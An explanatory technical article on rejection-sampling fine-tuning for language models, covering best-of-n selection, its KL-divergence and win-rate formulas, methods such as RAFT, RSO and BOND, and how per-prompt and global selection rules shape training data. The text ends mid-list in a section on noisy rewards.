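# Selection rules in best-of-n rejection sampling and the behaviors they amplify

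## How a model is trained on its own selected answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning improves a language model using its own output. Developers have the model answer each of many questions several times, score the answers automatically, discard the poor ones and train the model on the rest. The method requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no human-written answers. AI companies use it to train chat assistants, mathematical reasoners and coding agents. The rule for choosing which answers to keep determines the training data, so it shapes much of how the method changes the model, whether or not developers want those effects.

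### Basic terms

A language model takes in a prompt, such as a question or a programming task, and produces a completion one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program uses these probabilities to draw one at random, so the same prompt can give different completions. Researchers call such a model a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. For a prompt x, the policy π gives each completion y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

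Something has to rate the completions. One kind of scorer is a verifier, which passes or fails a completion, for instance by comparing its final number with a known answer or by running unit tests on a program. The probability that a single completion passes is the prompt's pass rate. For an essay or a piece of advice no such check exists, and developers turn to a reward model, a second neural network that converts a prompt and a completion into a number. They train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI model looks at two completions for one prompt and picks the better. The usual recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, sets out in full, is the Bradley–Terry model. Under it a completion a with score r_a beats a completion b with score r_b with probability

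P(a beats b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)).

Training adjusts the network until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. Only the difference between the two scores affects the result. A reward model can be trained on a fairly modest amount of data. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons for an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of them.

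The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair a prompt with a completion and adjust the model's weights to make that completion more probable, which amounts to minimizing −log π(y | x). This expression doesn't include a score, so in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, scores affect the model only by determining which completions are kept. A completion that scored far above the rest gets no more weight than one that was barely selected, and discarded completions have no effect. Reinforcement learning algorithms work differently. The one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt and makes below-average answers less probable.

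### The cycle and the reward matrix

Developers first choose M prompts. The simplest option is to reuse prompts from an earlier fine-tuning stage, though Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. For each prompt, they sample N completions from the current model, at a temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities) high enough for the completions to differ. The scorer then rates all M × N completions. The scores form a reward matrix R, with one row per prompt and one column per sample, so r_ij is the score of the j-th completion for the i-th prompt. The developers use a selection rule to choose entries from this matrix, then fine-tune the model on the corresponding prompts and completions. They can stop there or repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

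Lambert gives a toy matrix with five prompts and four completions each:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model that had first learned from a stronger model's reasoning wrote 8 completions for each of 40,000 chemical reactions, or 320,000 in total. A verifier checked each predicted product against the recorded one, and the basic rule was to keep every completion that passed. One of the study's two models, with 27 billion parameters, already got 85.8% of its samples right. At that rate, roughly 275,000 completions pass, and according to the paper, plain filtering "would mostly retrain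 it on solved reactions".

Training a model on its own samples can change it however those samples are selected, so an improvement after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the scorer helped. The code that accompanies Lambert's book therefore pairs each run trained on the highest-reward completions with a control run trained on randomly chosen ones, and tests both on grade-school math problems. If the first run does not beat the control, either the reward model or the set of samples provides no useful signal on those problems.

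### Three procedures that share a name

The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it refers to a method for drawing from a complicated distribution p when one can only draw from a simpler distribution q. A statistician finds a constant c such that p(y) never exceeds c·q(y), draws y from q, and accepts it with probability p(y) / (c·q(y)). The accepted draws then follow p exactly. In Lambert's explanation of the language-model version, the current model corresponds to q and "high-quality completions" correspond to p.

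Selecting a model's answers for training matches statistical rejection sampling exactly in one case, when the scorer is a verifier and the rule keeps every completion that passes. Each completion's acceptance probability is then either one or zero. For a given prompt x, the kept completions follow the policy's own distribution restricted to passing answers, so each passing completion y has probability π(y | x) divided by the pass rate, and each failing completion has probability zero. Keeping the best of N completions is different because whether a completion is kept depends on the others sampled for the same prompt, while statistical rejection sampling judges each draw independently.

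Best-of-n sampling generates n completions for a user's question and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Nakano and colleagues called this rejection sampling in their work on WebGPT, and such usage is one source of the confusion between the two terms. They sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one their reward model ranked highest. With 64 samples, their largest model's answers won 68% of human comparisons against single answers from the same model. Training with reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model gave a win rate of 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may explain part of the gap, and that many attempts let the system visit more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. Lambert lists WebGPT among the seminal works that use rejection sampling, although the best WebGPT model was never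 trained on the answers it selected.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning builds the effect of selection into the model's weights. After training, the model generates one answer per prompt, and that answer should resemble those the selection would have kept. It needs the extra samples only during training, whereas a best-of-64 system generates 64 answers to every question for as long as it runs. The fine-tuned model also carries whatever the selection favored into every later answer, including answers to prompts outside the training set.

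### From board games to chatbots

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a loop they called expert iteration to teach a neural network Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The network learned to imitate strong moves found by a slow tree search, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. It then guided the next search, which found stronger moves still. With a well-trained network as guide, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The same loop works for a language model when sampling and selecting answers replace the tree search, because the selected answers are on average better than the model's typical answer, and the model can improve by imitating them.

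Best-of-n reached language models through work on summarization. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues sampled several summaries and took the one that a reward model scored highest. The WebGPT team built on their reward-model method. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues added the training step for reasoning problems. They had a model write out its reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process.

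In 2023 the method spread to general training. *RAFT* (Dong et al.) fine-tuned models on the samples that a reward model ranked highest. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre et al.) alternated between generating a dataset and fine-tuning on the samples that scored above a reward threshold. Meta used rejection sampling the same year to train the chat version of Llama 2. By 2025 the method was also being used to train agents that operate a web browser. *BrowserAgent* (2025), which trained one, calls the method "a widely adopted strategy" and credits it to RAFT.

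### The method in 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-known recent example. DeepSeek first trained its model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones. A fixed rule checked some answers, and an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared others with the reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, so the filter selected for style as well as correctness.

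This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 others, such as writing and factual questions. Most of the 804,745 examples are mathematics (395,285) or code (211,129), while logic and science have only about 10,000 each. Supervised fine-tuning on this set was followed by a second round of reinforcement learning.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for robots and other physical agents, adopts this arrangement and reports more of the settings. Its developers sampled 4 completions per query from a model that had just been through reinforcement learning and kept those that reached a reward threshold set for the type of task. Further filtering left about a million examples. They trained the clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples, rather than the model that wrote them, and used the result to start the second stage of reinforcement learning. Their reason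 was that reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an expensive way to scale it up.

Discarding whole attempts is wasteful for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning "a standard method for training LLM agents", but notes that on hard tasks failed attempts make up a large share of the data and may be partly right. The researchers had a second model judge each step of the failed attempts, then left the bad steps out of the training loss but kept them in the context. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, ordinary filtering raised the rate of solved tasks by 2.4% and the step-wise version raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. According to *GLM-5* (2026), that model's developers used rejection sampling in preparing data for logic, coding and agent tasks, and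 similarly kept erroneous segments of agent records as context without training the model to reproduce them.

On-policy distillation has partly replaced rejection sampling as a way to train a final model from specialist models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training expert models for separate domains, sampling answers from them, and using the selected answers to teach the final model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes merging more than ten specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and training pulls its token probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. Lambert identifies several other 2026 models that follow this pattern but adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about it. Selection remains common at the earlier stage when developers assemble the fine-tuning data, but some teams do without it. For example,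 *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, in the main phase of fine-tuning a family of open models, the developers used all the recorded attempts of two stronger models, right or wrong.

It is easier to find out whether developers select answers than how they do it. Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning, and notes that it has no canonical implementation and that there is no good account of why it works so well. Recent reports leave out parts of the selection method. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) mentions candidate responses from several models and "multi-stage verification" when it describes the fine-tuning data, but gives no rule for which candidates are kept. Even the description of the data in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the number of samples per prompt and whether a problem with many correct answers could contribute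 all of them.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a large open model from NVIDIA, gives more detail and shows that one training set can combine several selection rules. The answers come from other companies' models rather than the model being trained. For chat, a reward model picks the best of several candidates for each turn. For GPU programs, the developers discard every candidate that fails to compile or computes wrong results, then keep the fastest of the rest. For competitive programming, which supplied 3.5 million examples, the report says only that the developers used rejection sampling.

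In the toy matrix above, changing only the selection rule produces different training sets from the same model, samples and scorer. Keeping the best completion in each row gives five examples, one per prompt, with scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole matrix also gives five examples, but two of them answer prompt 3 and none answers prompt 5. Keeping every completion that scores at least 0.6 gives eight examples, two each for prompts 2, 3 and 4 and one each for prompts 1 and 5.

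## Keeping the best answer to each prompt

The simplest selection rule keeps the highest-scoring response in each row of the reward matrix and discards the rest, so every prompt supplies exactly one training example. This rule fits how developers train reward models, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Training therefore teaches the network to compare responses within a row, and nothing in it puts the scores for different prompts on a common scale. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, give this as one of their reasons for selecting prompt by prompt.

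### The best-of-n distribution

Take one prompt x, and let F(y) be the probability that a fresh completion from the policy scores no higher than y. F(y) is then y's percentile among the model's own answers, written as a fraction. Suppose that scores are continuous, so that ties never occur. For y to win among n samples, one of the n draws must be y and each of the other n − 1 must score lower, which happens with probability F(y)^(n−1). The best-of-n policy is therefore

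π_n(y | x) = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π(y | x).

With n = 4, the best possible completion becomes four times as likely, a median completion half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and a completion at the 10th percentile 250 times less likely. With n = 16, a median completion becomes about 2,000 times less likely. No completion can become more than n times as likely, but a poor one can lose nearly all its probability. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-of-n distribution also solves a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of the percentile and a penalty of weight 1/(n − 1) keeps the model near its starting point. The paper observes that because the logarithm falls steeply near zero, the rule does more to steer the model away from bad answers than toward the very best ones.

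The same multiplier determines how selection changes a trait's frequency. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a prompt contain emoji. If those answers are spread evenly over the scorer's ranking, their share among the winners stays at 10%. If they are spread evenly within the top half, their share approaches 20% as n grows. If they make up the whole top tenth, their share is 1 − 0.9^n, or 34% at n = 4, 81% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 64. These results are the same whether the scorer rewards emoji or something that accompanies them.

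### How far selection moves the model

Let U be the winner's percentile. The derivation above gives it the density n·u^(n−1) between 0 and 1, and two standard measures follow. The win rate, meaning the chance that the winner outscores one fresh sample, is the average of U, which is n/(n+1). Symmetry gives the same answer: among n + 1 independent samples each is equally likely to be the best, and n of them belong to the best-of-n policy. The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of the multiplier:

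KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log U] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because E[log U] equals −1/n. The last column below adds the winner's expected score, in standard deviations above the model's average, for scores that follow a normal distribution.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over one sample | Winner's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | +1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | +1.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | +1.77 |
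| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% | +2.07 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | +2.34 |

Neither formula depends on what the scorer measures. A scorer that ranked answers only by length, longest first, would produce nearly the same KL divergence and win rate as one that ranked them accurately by quality, because the win rate counts wins by the scorer's own ranking. People may see much less improvement. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers should have beaten single answers 98.5% of the time in the reward model's ranking, but they won only 68% of human comparisons. Some of that gap must come from noise in human judgment, and the rest from the reward model's mistakes.

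Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had long quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that the n samples are all different, but real models can produce duplicates. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, however large n is, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. The win rate never exceeds 75%.

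The error depends on how likely completions are to repeat. If no completion has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for an essay of several hundred words. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20. The formula also fails for long completions when the scorer is a verifier, because all passing answers tie. With a pass rate p and ties broken at random, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/p). For a problem the model solves half the time, this limit is again 0.69 nats.

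Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that best-of-n has essentially the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the original model. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept most of its other abilities. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with sampling repeatedly until an answer reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of answers qualify, that procedure has a divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. Matching the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16 takes a divergence of 2.14 nats instead of 1.84, but only 8.5 samples on average instead of 16.

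### Diminishing returns

The best answer improves more slowly as the number of samples, n, grows. Dong and colleagues show that if rewards stay within a range of width B, the average reward of the best of n samples exceeds the model's average by at most B·√(log n / 2). Quadrupling the number of samples from 8 to 32 raises this bound by 29%. Doubling the bound requires raising n to the fourth power, which means going from 8 samples to 4,096.

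Other work finds the same square-root relationship. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n, under strong assumptions, as a policy that multiplies each completion's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. The factor 1/β, which sets how strongly the policy favors high-reward completions, grows roughly as the square root of log n. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), experiments found that reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and later theory showed that this relationship is an upper limit.

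Best-of-n can apply only a modest amount of optimization. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

### Training on the winners

Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes the average of −log π_θ(y | x), where π_θ is the model under training. Because the winners are samples from the best-of-n policy π_n, this average equals KL(π_n ‖ π_θ) plus a term that training cannot change. With unlimited winners and a flexible enough model, it is minimized when π_θ equals π_n. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation therefore makes the model at most as good as best-of-n applied to the model it started from.

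Actual training falls short of that limit. It provides only one winner for each prompt, so the model has to learn what winners have in common from many prompts. The loss also penalizes the model heavily for giving a winner too little probability, but only indirectly for leaving probability on answers that would lose. When Sessa and colleagues tested this on a news summarization task with n = 8, training on winners alone performed worse than objectives that also penalized the model for producing likely losers.

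Dong and colleagues ran the standard experiment on the whole procedure. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two replies. A separate reward model matched the human choice in 75% of held-out comparisons. In each round, they took 2,048 prompts, sampled n responses to each, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the current model for two epochs on the responses they kept. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising. For comparison, they trained the same starting model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for chat models.

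| Model | Sampling temperature in training | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO | – | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| RAFT, n = 8 | 0.85 | 2.180 | 3.953 |
| RAFT, n = 16 | 0.85 | 2.251 | 3.953 |
| RAFT, n = 32 | 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 |
| RAFT, n = 32 | 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here the preferred responses in the dataset, so lower is better. RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO with less damage to perplexity. Human judges also favored RAFT. Over 100 prompts, they preferred its n = 32, temperature 1.0 model 66 times and this PPO model 14 times. A PPO model with a weaker penalty for moving away from its starting point did better, but judges still preferred RAFT, 44 times to 32. The comparison was not quite even, because memory limits forced Dong and colleagues to train PPO through a small set of added weights,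 while RAFT updated the whole model.

In the table, eight samples per prompt raised the reward by 1.41, and going to 32 added only another 0.15. Total training time increased only from 5 hours to about 7, because training with 32 samples took 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18.

The same experiments allow a rough estimate of the imitation gap. At temperature 1.0, the best of 8 answers from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, while the model trained on such answers over many rounds ended at 2.143. With n = 32, the figures were 3.43 and 2.294. Measured from the starting reward of 0.772, training captured about 80% of the best-of-8 gain and 57% of the best-of-32 gain. These percentages are approximate because the test settings stayed fixed while the sampling settings varied. Still, raising n from 8 to 32 improved the selected answers much more than it improved the trained model.

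In theory, training can also be the better option. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, compares supervised fine-tuning on good answers with training a reward model to choose among an unaltered model's answers, using bit-string generation as a test case. When the models can represent the target exactly, fine-tuning learns faster than the reward-model approach as answers get longer. A chat model trained on a few thousand winning answers may be far from meeting that condition.

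### Choosing n and the temperature

The rule came into large-scale use in 2023, when Meta used it to train the chat version of Llama 2. The developers drew up to 100 answers to each training prompt and plotted the maximum and median reward. As the number of answers grew, the maximum kept rising while the median stayed flat, and the developers took the gap between them as the potential gain from training on the best answer. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers, and the developers trained the smaller models on the best of them.

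That distance depends on temperature as well as on n. A higher temperature spreads the scores more widely, which helps raise the maximum, but it also lowers the average score. Meta found that the best temperature shifted during training, so the developers had to keep retuning it. For a version already trained with human feedback, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3.

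Dong and colleagues found the opposite effect with a weaker model. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut the starting model's best-of-8 reward from 3.41 to 2.48. The models trained at the two temperatures had nearly the same reward, 2.198 and 2.143. At 0.7, the reward on test prompts fell well below the reward on training prompts. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on more varied answers generalizes better. They recommend the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger n to compensate.

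*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a later version of Meta's practice. For each prompt, the developers sampled 10 to 30 answers, usually from the best model of the previous round, and the reward model picked one. By the formula above, this moves the model at most 1.4 nats with 10 answers and 2.4 nats with 30. In later rounds, they added instructions on tone, style and format before sampling, which changed both the pool of candidates and the choice among them. For languages other than English, they checked that each answer was in the language and script of the prompt before ranking by reward.

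### When every answer is bad

The best of a prompt's samples can still be wrong. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, the probability that all 10 samples fail is 0.98^10, or 82%. With 30 samples, it is still 55%. In those cases the rule keeps a wrong answer, perhaps the most persuasive one, and fine-tuning gives it the same weight as a correct answer to an easier problem.

How often this happens depends on the model that does the sampling. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with a reference policy that performs the task well, and measure the share of the reference policy's answers that are at least N times less likely under the model. They prove that if the scorer recognizes success, the shortfall of best-of-n with about N samples matches this share up to constant factors. An answer that is a thousand times less likely under the model than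 under the reference policy usually won't appear among 30 samples, which leaves the scorer unable to select it.

Meta had this problem with Llama 3. Some winning answers contained buggy code, and the developers could not always test it by running it, because users often ask for pseudocode or a small edit to a larger program. So they filtered the winners again. For general data, they kept an answer if its reward was in the top quarter or if an earlier Llama model gave it full marks. The two signals often disagreed, and combining them found the most good examples in an internal test.

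For code, the developers had earlier Llama models judge correctness and style, and kept only answers that passed both checks. Benchmark results fell, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. The developers then revised some answers to the hardest prompts until those answers passed. Plain best-of-n would have kept all the removed prompts but also their faulty answers, so avoiding both problems requires improving the answers themselves.

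### Softer selection within a prompt

A developer who wants more data from the same samples can keep the top k answers to each prompt instead of one. The average percentile of the kept answers is (n − (k − 1)/2)/(n + 1). Keeping the top 4 of 16 gives an average of 85%, against 94% for the single best. Splitting the 16 samples into four groups of four and keeping the best of each would give only 80%, so ranking all the samples together uses them better. No answer's share of the data can grow by more than a factor of n/k, so the limit is a factor of 4 for both top-4-of-16 and best-of-4.

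Both rules depend only on rank, so a tiny difference in score counts as much as a huge one. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes the size of the difference into account. Its method, RSO, uses rejection sampling in the statistical sense and aims for a policy that weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). RSO accepts a candidate of reward r with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. It goes through the candidates repeatedly until it has accepted enough.

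With β = 0.5, a candidate one point below the best has a 14% chance of being accepted on each pass. The method becomes top-k selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, as β approaches zero, and approaches random choice as β grows. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of how far to trust the reward model. In a summarization test with β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, 0.5 gave the highest win rate, even though the reward model used for selection was also used to judge the results. Soft best-of-n applies a similar idea when answering users, drawing one of the n candidates at random with better odds for higher scores.

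RSO differs from RAFT in its training step too. Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates, accepted 8, arranged them in pairs and had the reward model label the better of each pair. Training then raised the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, so the losers also taught the model something. They report how often a large language model preferred each trained model's output to a reference text:

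| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT, training on the best answer | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| Pairs of ordinary samples | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Pairs of samples accepted by RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% |

Most of the improvement over RAFT came from training on pairs, and the sampling method added only one to three points. Sampling had a bigger effect in human ratings. When raters chose among three summaries, they picked the one from RSO 48% of the time, the one from a model trained on pairs of ordinary samples 10% of the time, and the one from a model trained directly on the original human comparisons 21% of the time.

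### Distilling the distribution directly

Because the best-of-n density has an explicit formula, developers can train toward it using more than just the winning answers. BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, estimates a completion's percentile by comparing its score with those of a few other samples for the same prompt. It then minimizes a weighted sum of two divergences. The forward divergence, KL(π_n ‖ π_θ), is the ordinary loss on winners. The backward divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_n), averages over the model's own answers and penalizes those that best-of-n would rarely return. On the summarization task, an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the average log percentile about as much as the backward term alone.

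Sessa and colleagues also found a way to approximate best-of-n for large n without drawing n samples per prompt. The best of n draws from a best-of-n policy has the same distribution as the best of n² draws from the original, since raising F to the power n twice gives F^(n²). Ten rounds of training with n = 2 would therefore amount to best-of-1,024 if each round matched its target exactly. Their practical version draws three samples per prompt at each step, one from the model and two from a slowly moving average of its past weights. Google used this method to train the Gemma 1.1 chat models. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it reached higher reward for a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths.

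Two other methods from 2024 have the same target. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best of n answers with a loss that contrasts the best answer with the worst. Models trained with it achieved high win rates, while aspects of their answers unrelated to the reward changed little. Variational best-of-n, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, uses only the backward divergence, which, according to Sessa and colleagues, risks collapsing the policy onto too few answers.

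Newer work keeps selection when the model answers users and trains the model to work well with it. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) applies the training loss to the answer that best-of-n returns, instead of to a single sample. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* presents this as an alternative to repeated distillation. This kind of loss lets a model try several different approaches to a problem, since a poor attempt does little harm if another of the n succeeds. Distillation discourages this variety because the distilled model gets only one attempt.

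## Ranking all answers together or using one threshold

Choosing the best answer to each prompt means comparing an answer only with others in the same row of the reward matrix. A global rule compares it with every answer in the matrix, across all prompts. One such rule, top-K-overall, ranks all M × N answers by score and keeps the top K. Another keeps every answer that scores at least a fixed threshold τ.

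Top-K-overall and a fixed threshold can produce the same training set on a single batch, since the K highest scores are those above some cutoff. Across batches, top-K-overall keeps the training set the same size, so the cutoff moves as scores change. With a fixed threshold, a larger share of answers passes as the model improves, so the filter weakens unless the developers raise the threshold.

In the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, which contains the toy matrix, Lambert points out that top-K-overall with K = 1 picks the same answer as best-of-n when there is only one prompt. The choice between per-prompt and global rules therefore matters only when developers build training data from many prompts.

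### The matrix worked through

Here are the selections that three rules make from Lambert's five prompts:

| Prompt | Scores | Average | Best per prompt | Top five overall | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
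| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |

The global rule replaces the answer to prompt 5 with a second answer to prompt 3, which raises the average score of its five answers from 0.76 to 0.78. The training data may not be better, because an answer that scores 0.7 on prompt 3 may not be better than one that scores 0.6 on prompt 5. Even if it is, the training set already had a 0.9 answer to prompt 3, and it has lost its only answer to prompt 5.

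### Why scores for different prompts may not be comparable

For a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the Bradley–Terry training loss is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Adding a number c(x), which can be different for every prompt, to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the c(x) terms cancel in the difference (r(x, a) + c(x)) − (r(x, b) + c(x)). Two reward models can therefore fit the human comparisons equally well even if one scores the answers to one prompt above the answers to another and the other model does the reverse.

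Suppose a second reward model adds 0.3 to the score of every answer to prompt 5, so its row becomes 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9. The best answer to each prompt stays the same. The top five overall now include two answers to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1, and prompt 3 loses its second answer. Under the 0.6 threshold, prompt 5 supplies four answers instead of one, and the training set grows from 8 answers to 11. The human comparisons give no reason to prefer the first model's scores to the second's.

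Adding the same constant to every prompt's scores does less harm. It doesn't change which answers top-K-overall selects, but it does change which ones pass a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models of different sizes on the same chat comparisons. To bring the starting model's average reward to about zero, they had to subtract 4.82 from one reward model's scores and 14.4 from the other's, so a threshold tuned for the first would have been useless for the second.

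In practice the offsets are not arbitrary, because one network scores all the prompts. If it has learned to give higher scores to accurate or polite answers, it will probably do so across many prompts. A good scorer should also reflect real differences between prompts, since a model may answer a cooking question well and a tax question badly. But a global rule treats a real difference in quality the same way as an accidental offset, and developers cannot determine from the training loss how much of each they have.

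### What each rule selects on

Write the score of answer j to prompt i as r_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij, where μ is the overall average, a_i is how far the prompt's own average lies above or below it, and e_ij is how far the answer lies above or below its prompt's average. The variance then splits into two parts:

Var(r) = Var(a) + Var(e).

A per-prompt rule selects only on e, the difference between an answer's reward and its prompt's mean reward. A global rule selects on a + e, where a is the part of the reward shared by all answers to a prompt, so its choices depend partly on which prompt an answer belongs to. In Lambert's matrix, the total reward variance is 0.0389, of which 0.0039, or 10%, is between prompts. Adding 0.3 to every reward in row 5 raises the between-prompt share to 24% and leaves the within-prompt variance at 0.0350.

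The size of this effect is easy to calculate if both parts are normally distributed. Here ρ is the between-prompt share of the variance, and each rule keeps one in 16 answers from a pool containing 16 answers to each of many prompts. The table shows how far above average the kept answers score, in standard deviations of the overall score, and splits the global rule's gain by source.

| ρ | Global rule, gain from prompts | Global rule, gain from answers | Best per prompt, gain from answers |
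|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

The global rule always gains 1.97 in total, so its training set has the higher average score. But once prompts account for more than about a fifth of the variance, the per-prompt rule finds answers that are further above what the model usually gives to the same prompt. Comparing the two training sets by average reward would hide this difference. The global rule also changes the mix of prompts. At ρ = 0.5, a prompt whose average is one standard deviation above the norm contributes about 1.9 answers to the global set, while prompts one standard deviation below the norm contribute about one answer per 80 prompts.

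Training can use only the gain from better answers, because users choose the prompts. Dong and colleagues treat each prompt separately in RAFT for a related reason. Their objective is the average reward over a given distribution of prompts, and a flexible enough model maximizes it by giving each prompt its own highest-reward answer.

### Local ranking in RAFT

Dong and colleagues also describe a global version of their method, RAFT, which samples one answer to each of many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring 1/K of the answers. No prompt can appear twice, but with K = 32 about 97% of the prompts drop out of each batch. Dong and colleagues mainly use local ranking, their name for the per-prompt rule, and call comparison across prompts "meaningless" with a Bradley–Terry reward model. RAFT depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly scaled reward model harms RAFT less than it harms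 PPO.

They concede that global ranking is more sample-efficient where rewards are comparable, but don't say by how much. The top row of the table above shows roughly how large the difference is when there is no variance between prompts. The global rule gains 1.97 from 16 samples per kept answer, and best-of-n would need about 25 samples to match it. This is because the per-prompt rule has to keep one answer per prompt, even when all the samples for that prompt are mediocre or several are good.

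In an appendix, they tested how RAFT and PPO cope with wrong scores. They trained RAFT with 32 samples per prompt and added errors to the rewards in three ways:

- Every score received random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
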